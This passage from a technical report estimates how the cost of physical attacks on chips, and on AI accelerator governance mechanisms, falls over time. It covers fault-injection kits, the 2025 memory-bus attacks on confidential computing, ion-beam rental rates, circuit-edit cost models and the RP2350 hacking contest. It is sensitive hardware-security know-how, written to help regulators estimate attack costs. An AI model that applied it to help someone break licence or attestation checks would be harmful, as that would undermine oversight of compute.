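The recorded prices of electromagnetic and laser tools can't be used to estimate how long prices take to halve, because each entry is a different tool. Dividing the ChipSHOUTER's price by that of O'Flynn's design would measure the gap between two products rather than a fall in price over time. An estimate needs two dated prices for the same capability on the same basis, so a new instrument should not be compared with a second-hand one, or an assembled product with a list of parts.

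### When a cheap kit can replace an expensive one

Almost all the cheap kits in the table were designed for, or tested on, small and slow chips. Accelerators are large and fast, so a kit's price applies to them only if the kit can carry out the same attack on them. This depends mostly on sampling rate for power analysis, pulse precision for glitching and electromagnetic attacks, and spot size for lasers.

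A data-center GPU could plausibly run at 1.7 GHz. At 200 MS/s, the Husky would take one sample for every eight or nine clock cycles. O'Flynn's 2013 result needed about one sample per cycle, which would be 1,700 MS/s on this chip. For attacks on the chip's main circuits, $640 is therefore too low a price for the recording equipment, and the estimator should look up the price of a much faster instrument.

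NewAE lists a minimum glitch width of about 1 nanosecond for the ChipWhisperer-Lite. A pulse of that width is shorter than one clock cycle on a slow microcontroller but lasts nearly two cycles at 1.7 GHz, so the attacker has less control over the resulting fault on the faster chip.

Aysu, Ganji and colleagues interviewed 76 people from the ChipWhisperer community for *An Open Source Ecosystem for Implementation Security Testing*. They counted 56 mentions of problems with scaling and compatibility, especially in high-performance or large-scale settings, and 20 mentions of a steep learning curve. Most interviewees already used the kit, so they probably understate how hard it is for newcomers.

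With electromagnetic pulses, the position of the coil matters as well. *EMMap* (Santhosh, Naik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that moving the probe by a few millimetres changes how often faults occur and what kind they are, and that regions of a large chip respond differently to the same pulse. It recommends a coarse scan of the whole chip followed by finer scans of the promising regions. On a 1 mm grid, a microcontroller 3 mm across has 9 positions to try, while an 800 mm² accelerator has 800. O'Flynn adds that the same physical chip may need very different settings when it runs a different design. A $50 injector therefore reduces the equipment cost, but the search still takes much longer on an accelerator. The cost estimate should include the labour for those hours and the motorized stage that moves the probe, which the $50 does not cover.

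Spot size is the hardest requirement to meet cheaply. Ledger's engineers compared their simple lens with a calibrated module that focuses to under 10 micrometres (µm) and saw no difference, although they judged only by eye, from images. On an accelerator with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a spot 10 µm wide would cover nearly 8,000 of them. Liu and colleagues report that experimenters in 2016 could still flip single bits on chips with 45 nm features, with some limitations, and they cite a 2018 study at 28 nm. Leading accelerators use process nodes several generations newer. The $500 laser set-up may still cause errors on such a chip, but it is unlikely to flip one chosen bit.

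Whether that protects a governance mechanism depends on which error the attacker needs to cause. Liu and colleagues reproduce a 2022 overview of the cheapest method for each kind of fault. On a small AVR microcontroller, making the chip skip an instruction took $10 of electromagnetic equipment, setting or clearing a chosen bit took $30,000, and flipping one took a laser costing about $100,000. If skipping one instruction is enough to get past a licence check, the $10 figure is the relevant one.

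Size and speed do not protect a processor on their own, either. According to the same overview, $30 of voltage-glitching equipment can corrupt a random byte on Intel and AMD processors. Accelerators also contain small controllers that may run more slowly than the main circuits, and if the licence check runs on one of these, a cheap kit may be enough after all. Including the targeted circuit's clock speed and location next to the tool's price in the baseline would help a later reviewer.

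### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Equipment prices have recently fallen most sharply for attacks on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a protected workload's memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs an attestation that the protection is on. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that each use a small device inserted between the server's memory modules and their slots.

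The usual comparison is with *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), the source of the $170,000 figure. Because the processor did not encrypt memory addresses, they could record which ones a program used. They recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run of each of two test applications, a spell-checker and a data store.

| Attack | Equipment | Affected processors | What the attackers obtained |
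|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2019 | Analyzer from $6,500 a month to rent, up to $170,000 to buy | Intel with SGX, DDR4 memory | Memory access patterns |
| BadRAM, late 2024 | $10 | AMD | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon, DDR4 | Attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | $50 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon; AMD with SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Read and write access to protected memory |
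| *TEE.fail*, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Intel attestation key, in about 15 minutes; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

SGX is Intel's protection and SEV-SNP is AMD's. The list of affected Intel processors comes from Intel. The Hacker News quotes the Battering RAM researchers on its price, and KU Leuven, where several of them are based, puts it at under 50 euros. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* attributes WireTap's low price to second-hand electronics, and SecurityWeek is also the source for BadRAM's $10 price. The times come from secondary sources. The 45 minutes is from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and the 15 minutes is from a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

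These times cover only the exploitation phase. The equipment prices leave out the server and the researchers' labour, and that labour was probably the largest cost of the first break. *TEE.fail*, for instance, required the team to work out how the processor spreads data across its memory modules.

The choice of starting price affects the halving time here as much as it did for ChipWhisperer. From $170,000 in 2019 to $1,000 in 2025, the halving time is about ten months. If an attacker in 2019 could have finished within one month on the cheapest rented analyzer, the price fell from $6,500 to $1,000 and the halving time is 2.2 years. The $170,000 analyzer could store 64 GiB, which Lee and colleagues calculated would hold about 14 seconds of memory commands. The rented one could store 4 GiB, which would hold less than a second. Whether that is enough depends on how long the secret takes to pass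 through memory.

The targets changed too. Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors use deterministic memory encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same text. The older design that Intel had dropped did not have this weakness. The weakness is part of the reason the 2025 attackers, using cheaper tools, got more valuable results than Lee and colleagues. It would not have changed an estimate for a chip already in service, but it would have made an estimate carried over from one generation to the next wrong.

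Old instruments account for another part of the fall in price. They made *TEE.fail* cheap, and CyberInsider reports that they included parts from the test-equipment maker Keysight. Such instruments are slower than current ones, but WireTap got around this by slowing down the memory, as SC Media reports and Keysight (2025) confirms. An owner who controls the whole server can do this, but an outsider cannot. Because the owner may be the one attacking a governance mechanism, it is wrong to assume that the attacker's equipment must keep up with the chip's normal speed.

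Battering RAM redirects memory traffic instead of listening to it, so it needs no recording instrument and costs far less than WireTap. At $50, it still costs five times as much as BadRAM, an earlier device by some of the same researchers. Battering RAM passes the server's startup checks, which *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) identifies as a defence against this kind of attack. Defences can apparently raise the price of attack equipment, though here by only $40.

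The equipment price for attacking one AMD processor generation has since fallen to zero. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed for the key that signs their attestations. A table of hardware kits alone would omit this attack, so the record should also have a row for the cheapest attack on each protection that needs no equipment.

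#### The effect on GPU attestation

None of the three 2025 attacks broke a GPU. A customer who rents a protected server with a GPU gets separate evidence for the processor and the GPU, according to Intel's documentation for its own checking service. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's evidence, they passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. They showed this on a notebook-hosting tool and a chatbot interface.

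The GPU evidence was genuine but came from the wrong machine. If a regulator relied on such evidence to learn where a workload ran, deceiving it would cost as much as breaking the processor next to the GPU, plus getting access to one uncompromised GPU elsewhere. An attestation scheme that tied the GPU's evidence more tightly to its own server might raise that cost, but an estimator would have to check how each scheme does this.

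The $1,000 can't be used as the price of tapping the accelerator's own memory, because these attacks depend on memory modules that plug into slots, and a data-center GPU usually has its memory inside the chip package. The links between GPUs are more exposed. According to *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, a post by the vendor Chutes, data travels unencrypted between Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs on the same board, and Nvidia considers a physical tap on those connections outside its protection. No price for such a tap is on record, so any estimate for a mechanism that depends on those links still needs one.

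#### The vendors' replies

Intel considers WireTap, Battering RAM and *TEE.fail* out of scope, and AMD takes the same position on the last two, which affect its processors. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said an integrity mode on 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it did not offer this as an answer to WireTap, which only observes memory traffic. AMD said it planned no mitigations for *TEE.fail* in its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

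These replies matter to an estimator because they mean the low prices will probably last as long as the affected processors do. The common alternative is to rely on guarded buildings. *TEE Anchor* observes that machines in well-guarded data centers resist these attacks better, because someone has to install the device by hand. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have started checking that a server is in a trusted cloud facility. This works when the building's operator is honest, but an operator trying to escape a licence controls the guards, so an estimate shouldn't add anything for them in that case.

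## Tracking the price of ion-beam and electron-microscope time

An attacker needs a focused ion beam (FIB) to rewire a circuit inside a chip, and a scanning electron microscope (SEM) to photograph the smallest structures. Most attackers would rent these machines, so the price to track is the hourly rate. Recent fee schedules mostly show rates rising, and any fall since 1999 is modest even after adjusting for inflation, although writers on chip security often say that FIB time keeps getting cheaper. The rate matters less for an accelerator than for a smartcard, because one ruined accelerator can cost as much as a hundred hours on the machine.

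### What the machines do and what an attacker pays for

A FIB fires a narrow beam of ions, usually gallium, at the chip. At low current the beam produces an image, and at higher current it removes material. With certain gases it can also deposit metal or insulation. An attacker can therefore cut a wire, join two wires, or bring a buried signal to the surface, where a probe can reach it. *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) reports that the hacker Christopher Tarnovsky bypassed the protective mesh of an Infineon security chip by rewiring it with a FIB, then read the chip's firmware.

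A scanning electron microscope (SEM) helps attackers find the wire they want, though it can't rewire the chip. Some SEMs also show the voltage on a wire, which lets attackers read signals as the chip runs.

New FIBs have not become cheaper. Kömmerling and Kuhn priced a modern FIB at just under $500,000 in 1999, or about $1 million in 2026 dollars. A trade article from about 2014, Electronic Design's *FIB Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable in Advanced Node Design*, gives a price of more than $1 million. Semiconductor Engineering gives $500,000 and up, with the best machines costing millions.

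Few attackers need to buy a FIB. The University of Utah charges companies $144 an hour to use one, so $1 million would pay for almost 7,000 hours. Buying makes sense for someone who plans to edit thousands of chips, as in the billion-dollar project Petrie has in mind, or who can't let outsiders see the work.

Most attackers would have to pay for an operator on top of the machine's hourly rate. According to Electronic Design, FIB tools are only partly automated, and success depends on experience, especially in judging when the beam has reached the right layer. At four universities that publish rates with and without an operator, the operator adds 56% to 100% to the rate for outside companies.

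### Have hourly rates fallen since 1999?

Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that companies all over the world rented out FIB time for a few hundred dollars an hour. In 2017, Wang and colleagues put the price at "a couple hundred dollars per hour" and said that FIBs were cheaper and easier to access than ever. In 2018, Skorobogatov wrote that machines were available in many places for less than $100 an hour. An informal estimate from 2025 is $100 to $350 an hour, depending on the university.

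Prices appear to fall steadily up to 2018, but the figures may describe different customers. MIT.nano's *Characterization.nano Equipment Usage Rates* (2026) lists an hour on the same FIB at $87.50 for academics and $376.25 for outsiders. NC State used to charge its own researchers $60 and companies $250. "Below $100" and "a couple hundred" could therefore both have been true on the same day. An estimate should state whether the attacker would pay the academic rate, like a graduate student with a laboratory account, or the outside rate, like a smuggler's front company.

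The table gives rates for outside customers where the source lists them separately. The 2026-dollar figures are approximate and are based on US consumer prices, which have roughly doubled since 1999 and risen by about 40% since 2013. The 2013 entry comes from the *Nanofab Usage Fee Schedule* (2013) of NIST, the US standards agency. Sources for the newer entries include Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025), the University of Utah's *Industry User Rates* (2026), Clemson University's *Billing Rates* and NC State's *Pricing* (2026).

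| Date | Source | FIB rate per hour | In 2026 dollars | Operator, extra per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kömmerling and Kuhn | "A few hundred" | About $600, if it meant $300 | Probably included |
| 2013 | *Nanofab Usage Fee Schedule* | $254 and $325 | About $355 and $455 | $119 |
| 2017 | Wang and colleagues | "A couple hundred" | About $270 | Not stated |
| 2018 | Skorobogatov | Below $100 | Below $130 | Not stated |
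| 2025 | Virginia Tech | $102 | About $105 | $92 |
| 2026 | University of Utah | $144 | $144 | $144 |
| 2026 | Clemson University | $175 | $175 | Not stated |
| 2026 | NC State | $263 | $263 | Not stated |
| 2026 | MIT.nano | $376 | $376 | $323 |

The FEI Helios 650 appears twice. NIST charged $325 for it in 2013, and Utah charges $144 in 2026, which is lower by a factor of 3.2 after inflation. Much of that difference could come from the two laboratories' pricing policies, because universities also charge different prices in the same year. In 2026, MIT.nano charges $376 for a Helios 600, from the same product line, which is 2.6 times Utah's price.

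Following one laboratory's rates over time is safer, and those rates mostly go up. According to the University of Utah's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025), the company rate was due to rise from $138 to $144 in April 2026. NC State's rate went from $250 to $263. The University of Illinois Chicago raised its internal rate by 10% in July 2025, from $77 to $85 (UIC (2025)). MIT.nano kept its machine rate but raised its operator charge by about 10% between May and July 2026. University of Maine (2025) tells users of its microscopy laboratory to expect increases of 5% every July.

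A likely reason is that these laboratories set their fees to cover their costs, as NIST says it does with its hourly rates. Such fees depend on wages and running costs, so they don't necessarily fall when similar machines get cheaper second-hand.

The halving time from the previous section gives a rough long-run trend. Three universities in the table list an operator's charge, and University of New Mexico's *Laboratory Rates* lists $180 for the machine and $100 for the operator. The four totals are $194, $280, $288 and $699, with a median of $284. If the 1999 figure meant $300 with an operator, or $600 in 2026 dollars, the price has halved in about 25 years. If it meant $200, the halving time is about 55 years. Either way, the price would change little over an accelerator's service life.

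### Electron microscopes, new, used and desktop

SEM rates have a similar history. In 2008 the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory charged $106 an hour for a high-resolution SEM, counting direct costs only (*MSD Facilities Rates*). That is about $160 in 2026 dollars. NIST charged $125 in 2013, or about $175 in 2026 dollars. Outside companies now pay $90 or $91 for comparable machines at Utah and Virginia Tech, $175 at Clemson and $259 at MIT.nano. Adjusted for inflation, the older rates fall in the middle of this range.

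An archived 2024 copy of Clemson University's *Industry Charge Rates* lists company rates of $175 for most microscopes and $140 for a tabletop model. The rates for 2026–27 are the same, so both are slightly cheaper after inflation.

The tabletop model is much simpler, but renting it costs only 20% less, so desktop SEMs save little money for someone who rents by the hour. They matter more to an attacker who wants to own a microscope, work without witnesses and run it every night for months. At an assumed price of $40,000, a used or desktop SEM would cost as much as about 440 hours of rental at Utah's $90 hourly rate, ignoring repairs.

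Used equipment can be far cheaper than new. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a new probing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars to over $100,000, but thought a patient attacker could assemble the necessary tools for under $10,000 with a second-hand optical microscope. The saving on a used SEM could be smaller, because it needs a working vacuum system and electron source. An estimator should get a dated quotation for a specific machine in working order, since an average price for used SEMs combines machines ranging from scrap to nearly new.

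A cheap microscope also has to be good enough to trace the chip's circuits. The small Hitachi SEM that NIST included in its clean-room fee in 2013 magnified up to 10,000 times. At that magnification, a wire 15 nm wide, about as wide as the finest wires on a recent accelerator, appears 0.15 mm wide. That may be enough to detect the wire, but it is hardly enough to trace a circuit through a dozen layers.

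### Cheaper access is different from cheaper prices

Wang and colleagues claimed that FIBs were getting cheaper and easier to access. The evidence is stronger for easier access. In 1999, a little over a hundred organizations had a modern FIB, and the companies that rented out time were specialists. Today universities post price lists for outsiders online, and some bill by the half-hour or offer a discount at night. European evaluators have also moved low-end FIBs and SEMs into a less exotic equipment class.

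Access comes with conditions and fees that the hourly rate doesn't include. At NIST, staff can operate the machines for customers only if the project is non-proprietary and someone is available. Customers who want to do the work themselves must first qualify on each tool. NIST's 2013 schedule lists typical FIB training as five hours at up to $282 an hour, although the agency often waives the charges for certification. Five hours is enough to learn to use the machine safely, but far from enough to learn to edit a modern chip. Utah charges new outside customers a set-up fee.

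Commercial laboratories can supply the skill, but they normally work for the company that designed the chip and use its layout files to steer the beam. An attacker has only the finished chip and must first reconstruct the layout around the target. A reputable laboratory would also question a customer who wanted the licence circuit in a purchased GPU rewired but had no layout files. Those questions probably deter a smuggler more than the hourly rate does. A state with its own failure-analysis laboratory avoids them and may pay no rent for the equipment.

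An estimate could therefore record, next to the price, whether each class of attacker has access, with a date. When a class gains access, its cost-to-break can fall from "not available" to a few thousand dollars, even if no laboratory has changed its fees.

### Would it cost $1,000 to edit an accelerator?

The most important disagreement about these machines is over the cost of changing a modern accelerator's circuits. The informal 2025 estimate mentioned above puts it at probably less than $1,000. That assumes under an hour of FIB time, plus about a day of preparation if the attacker modifies only one chip. The preparation time comes from work on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller. According to the same estimate, gallium beams can edit features down to about 7 nm, helium beams can edit finer ones at three to five times the price, and an attacker would go in through the back of the silicon,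 where almost no current chip has wires or protection.

According to Electronic Design, chip designers could have a prototype edited within hours for hundreds or thousands of dollars. In *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), EAG Laboratories, a commercial laboratory, advertised edits on chips with single-digit-nanometre geometries and said it could produce hundreds of edited samples.

Petrie, by contrast, describes what makes these attacks hard. Common gallium machines have limited resolution, as mentioned earlier, and a design that spreads its protection across the chip would require thousands of edits. If the protective transistors sit right next to the ones that do useful work, each edit also risks breaking the chip.

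Node names are no longer measurements, and on chips sold as 5 nm the closest wires are about 30 nm apart, centre to centre. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes circuit-edit machines, gives an image resolution of 2.5 nm for its finest gallium model, so the beam can image such wires. Cutting one without touching its neighbours is harder. Electronic Design gave the smallest possible hole as 100 nm wide and up to 20 times as deep as it is wide. A hole that wide would cut across about three of those wires. Even at 28 nm and 20 nm, operators usually needed special techniques to reach the target. Machines have improved since then, but Petrie seems right about the difficulty, even if resolution is only part of the reason.

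Failed attempts probably matter more than either argument about beams. Akerson (2023), a Thermo Fisher employee, warns newcomers in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that even experts sometimes fail. A chip designer who ruins a prototype can take another from the wafer, but an attacker has to buy another accelerator. An unlocked accelerator also has to run at full load for months or years, while an edited prototype only has to last through testing.

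Let M be the cost of machine time and operator per attempt, P the cost of preparation, C the price of the chip, and p the share of attempts that succeed. The cost of each working unlocked chip is then

cost per unlocked chip = (M + P + (1 − p) × C) / p

At Utah's rates, M is $288 for one hour. P is $800, for eight hours of preparation at the $100 an hour used earlier, and C is again $30,000. All the success rates below are assumptions, because neither side of the argument gives one.

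| | One edit, no failures | One edit, 1 in 10 fails | One edit, half fail | 1,000 edits, 99.9% success each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and operator | $288 | $320 | $576 | $783,000 |
| Preparation | $800 | $889 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Chips destroyed | $0 | $3,333 | $30,000 | $52,000 |
| Total per unlocked chip | $1,088 | $4,542 | $32,176 | $837,000 |

The first column comes close to the $1,000 estimate, and an attacker who prepared chips in batches could get below it. But once more than about 3.5% of attempts fail, the destroyed chips cost more than everything else combined. Someone who tells a regulator that an edit costs $1,000 is in effect claiming a success rate above 96%, and the regulator should ask for evidence of that rate.

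The last column covers 1,000 separate edits per chip. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of success, only 37% of chips survive them all. The machine time alone costs far more than a new accelerator, and 1,000 hours is about six weeks of continuous work per chip. The column assumes that each edit takes a full hour and that the attacker notices a failure only at the end. Automation could greatly reduce the time and cost, but at six minutes per edit, the total would still be about $132,000.

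The two sides can therefore both be right about different chips. If one signal controls whether a licence is valid, the cost per chip is probably in the thousands of dollars, even with some failures. If an attacker has to change hundreds or thousands of independent circuits, editing makes no commercial sense at 2026 prices. An estimator should find out how many edits the mechanism requires before looking into hourly rates. In the column with one failure in ten, halving the price of the machine and operator would lower the total by only 3.5%.

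All of these are exploitation costs, but the attacker in the earlier example also destroyed ten accelerators during identification. Those accelerators cost as much as more than 1,000 hours on the FIB with an operator, so practising on a cheaper sibling product would save far more than a lower hourly rate would.

### The race between process nodes and tools

Machines that outsiders can rent may not be good enough to attack a new chip, but they improve during the chip's service life. Experts have underestimated these machines several times. In about 2014, Electronic Design complained of a "misperception" that circuit editing worked well only at 90 nm and 65 nm. By 2020, according to EAG Laboratories, many experts thought it was no longer feasible below 20 nm. Thermo Fisher now sells one machine for chips below 7 nm and another for 14 nm and above (Thermo Fisher Scientific's *FIB circuit edit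 and rapid prototyping*). These companies want to sell edits and machines, so they may play down failures, but circuit editing has clearly advanced to smaller nodes.

The FIBs available for rent are less capable than the best machines. University rate schedules list general-purpose models, and a listed rate does not show that the machine can edit a 5 nm chip. Eurofins FQL, which arranges edits for paying customers, covers products from 28 nm to 2 µm. Recording the smallest node that outside laboratories accept, with the date, would show this gap closing better than hourly rates do.

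Beam resolution alone is a poor measure of what a focused ion beam (FIB) machine can do. One of the FIBs that NIST rented out in 2013 already had a resolution of 2.5 nm, the same as Thermo Fisher's finest circuit-edit model today. The newer machine's advantages are mostly gentler milling, better gases and more accurate beam placement. Much of the remaining progress in gallium machines may come from software and technique, which could spread to older machines more cheaply than new hardware.

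Machines that use lighter ions have a finer beam but remove material more slowly, so the work takes more hours. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that the Zeiss Orion NanoFab could remove obstructing circuitry with 5 nm precision. If helium time costs three to five times as much as gallium time, as informally estimated, Utah's rate of $144 an hour becomes $432 to $720. This is still little compared with the price of an accelerator. Simon Fraser University's *User Rates* lists a helium ion microscope for companies at $25 an hour, presumably in Canadian dollars, but the price doesn't show whether the microscope has the equipment for circuit editing.

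Attackers who only want to read a key may not need to cut anything. In optical probing, a laser shines through the back of the chip, since silicon is transparent to infrared light, and the reflection reveals what the transistors are doing. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) cites a case where this method recovered a key from a 28 nm chip, but predicts that it will struggle at 7 nm and below, where the light is too coarse to pick out single gates. Failure analysts have been working on this limit, and in a discussion reported in the trade magazine EDFA (2026), engineers compared the usual 1,064 nm laser with a 785 nm one. The shorter wavelength should show details about a quarter smaller, but whether to use it depends on how thin the chip can be ground and how hot it gets.

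Software has reduced the labour too. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports extracting secrets from three hardware targets with automated measurements and deep learning, without knowledge of the chip's layout. Attackers who can do this avoid most of the reverse engineering, which is usually an expensive part of identification. However, the researchers could choose the secrets in the chip's memory, which an attacker may not be able to do on an accelerator.

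### What changes when power comes from the back

To improve performance, the newest manufacturing processes move the power wires from the front of the chip to the back, which covers the side through which failure analysts and attackers usually look. According to Electronics360, engineers normally thin the silicon at the back and then use lasers or a FIB from there, and the new metal layers close this route. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, an October 2026 conference abstract, goes further, saying that the most important optical techniques will no longer work.

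For an attacker, this removes the cheapest way to read signals from inside a chip. The remaining option is electron-beam probing, in which a beam like that of an SEM picks up the voltage on a wire. The beam needs a direct line of sight to the wire. According to the same abstract, most high-performance chips are expected to have more than ten metal layers on the front, with most of the local wiring at the bottom, so the attacker must first cut an access hole with a FIB without damaging anything important. Reading a key then requires FIB time and a skilled operator, and risks losing the chip, much like an edit.

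How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon chip manufacturers adapt their own failure analysis. Intel had to redevelop many of its test techniques for its version of backside power, and by 2023 its engineers had found the errors that colleagues deliberately planted in a test chip. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, November 2025) presents a full procedure from Intel for locating faults in chips with backside power. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), presented at the same conference by the chipmaker TSMC and Thermo Fisher, describes electron-beam probing of a chip on TSMC's A16 process, which also has backside power. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes locating faults from the heat that transistors give off.

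The manufacturers thus had working methods at about the time the first backside-power chips appeared. Attackers will lag behind, perhaps by years, because the manufacturers' laboratories have layout files, test equipment and as many samples as they want. It is reasonable to give a backside-power accelerator a higher cost-to-break at launch than its predecessor, but risky to assume the difference will last for the chip's whole service life.

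Almost all accelerators in data centers today were made without backside power. They may become easier to attack, because the tools that manufacturers are developing for chips with backside power also work on older ones. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific, electron-beam probing can reach the transistors from the front or the back, with much better resolution than optical probing. An accelerator made on a 5 nm process that was too fine for optical probing when the chip was sold could become readable once laboratories start renting out these machines.

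## Tracking skill, time and published methods

An attacker can rent a suitable machine and still not know how to use it. According to *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017), many universities rented out focused ion beam (FIB) machines from $50, but using one "requires a lot of training and expertise". The smartcard scoring table also gives more weight to time and expertise together than to equipment. Time and expertise can add up to 26 points over the two phases, or 29 if each phase takes more than four months, while equipment can add at most 15.

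Skill and time are harder to track than equipment because nobody publishes prices for them. Some of the most useful public figures come from a contest that Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, ran in 2024. The company offered money to anyone who could extract a secret from its new microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor with memory. The people who succeeded published their methods, with some of their hours and costs.

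### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 chip went on sale for about $1 in August 2024. It keeps keys and security settings in memory where each bit can be set only once. Chris Boross of Raspberry Pi thought the chip was "pretty safe and sturdy", according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to recover a 128-bit secret from a locked chip and gave entrants 30 days (*Can you hack our new chip*). Nobody claimed the prize, so the company doubled it and moved the deadline to the end of the year.

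Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, which announced the results in January 2025, reports that four entries succeeded and that the company paid each the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All five attacks require physical access to the chip. The prices in the table are Keysight's.

| Found by | Tool class | Cost | Workaround for chips already sold |
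|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage fault injection | Well under $1,000 | None |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault injection | "Relatively inexpensive" | Change a setting |
| Kévin Courdesses | Home-built laser bench | Under €1,000 | None |
| IOActive, a security company | FIB | $400 to $600 an hour with operator | Store secrets differently |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic fault injection | Not stated | Switch off the USB bootloader |

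Raspberry Pi never gave a cost-to-break in money, but it later lowered three of its judgements about its defences. It had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it is to inject several faults when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs. The slides for *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the finders of all five attacks, explain part of the first error. The company had tuned the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the USB bootloader runs on a slower clock.

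All three errors made the chip look harder to break than it was. One chip isn't enough to tell how large this bias usually is, but an estimator who relies on a designer's opinion of its own countermeasures should expect some bias.

The contest also shows that an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a secret costs more than the prize to extract. The $10,000 prize was still unclaimed in September 2024, but IOActive submitted its method that same month. At the $100 an hour used earlier, $10,000 pays for only 100 hours of work.

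Raspberry Pi's second contest, which started in July 2025, offered $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the code that decrypts the chip's firmware. After about six months without a winner, the company switched off some of the protections, and it later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). The code may be strong, but it is also plausible that, as a reader commented under the announcement, the bounty was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

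### Labour cost more than equipment

Muench called the challenge "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Assuming two months of full-time work at $100 an hour, the labour would come to about $32,000, though Muench gave no hours and may have worked part-time. Keysight puts the equipment for Cullen's attack, which used the same class of tool, at well under $1,000. Even a quarter of the $32,000 would be several times the cost of that equipment.

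IOActive's attack on the RP2350 shows how a new method can cut costs when machine prices stay the same. The chip stores its secrets in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that it permanently breaks down to write a 1. IOActive's paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), quotes a supplier's claim that detecting the state of this memory is "virtually impossible", and a similar judgement by Skorobogatov. A well-known security-testing firm had assumed the same in its threat models.

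An antifuse could be read by cutting out each bit and imaging it in a transmission electron microscope. A laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 a sample for this, so at one bit per sample, the 128-bit secret would have cost about $384,000. Zonenberg and colleagues instead scanned the memory with a focused ion beam (FIB), which makes written bits look brighter than blank ones. Chip manufacturers already used this effect to find defects.

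The team needed two practice chips and about three days in the laboratory to work out where each bit was. They estimate that each target chip would then take one day of preparation and a few hours of FIB time. They read one of the memory's 24 sections in about an hour. The secret's bits lie in 16 of those sections, so reading all 16 in full would take about 16 hours, or $6,400 at $400 an hour with an operator. Reading only the area around the secret should be cheaper.

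Keysight's estimate of several days per chip gives a higher total, possibly because it charges the FIB's hourly rate for polishing the chip. Three eight-hour days at Keysight's rates would cost $9,600 to $14,400, still less than 4% of the $384,000.

However, the old figure was probably too high, as with the $170,000 memory analyzer. Zonenberg and colleagues note that touching each bit with very fine probes would have cost far less for a short key at a known location. The new method is also limited because it reads bits in pairs and can't tell which bit of a pair is written. It therefore recovers a whole key only if the neighbouring bits are blank, which the team expects to be common in practice.

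### The revised chip

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released the A4 revision of the RP2350, which blocked four of the five attacks but not the ion-beam one (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*). It stopped making the original chip and withdrew unsold stock. By then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and two of the five attacks had no workaround on the original chip.

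A year later the A4 was broken too. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, describes work at Ledger that turned the chip's disabled debugging functions back on and recovered a test secret. Plin located the circuits to attack from the infrared light that transistors give off when they switch, then changed two bits with a laser. The light was so weak that each comparison between two sets of images took about 11 hours of exposures, and Plin made five comparisons. These narrowed the laser search to about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. After calibration, the laser step took as little as five seconds.

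The equipment cost about $250,000, but that is what one well-equipped laboratory used, and cheaper equipment might also work. Courdesses had attacked the original revision with a home-built laser for under €1,000. But Plin's two targets were only 1.7 micrometres apart, and it is unclear whether a cheap bench could hit them reliably. The exploitation cost is also uncertain, because Plin tested only one chip. If each new chip needs its own calibration, the time per chip would be far more than five seconds.

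Plin, the sole author, was an intern at Ledger. The attack extends a 2025 method that other researchers had used to locate individual bits on three processors. Within about a year of that method's publication, an intern could use the idea against a chip that its maker had just strengthened. An intern at a specialist laboratory has expert colleagues and expensive equipment, so this doesn't mean that a beginner could do it alone. Under ENISA's definitions, it would still count as expert work because it adapts a method to a new chip.

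### What carries over to an accelerator

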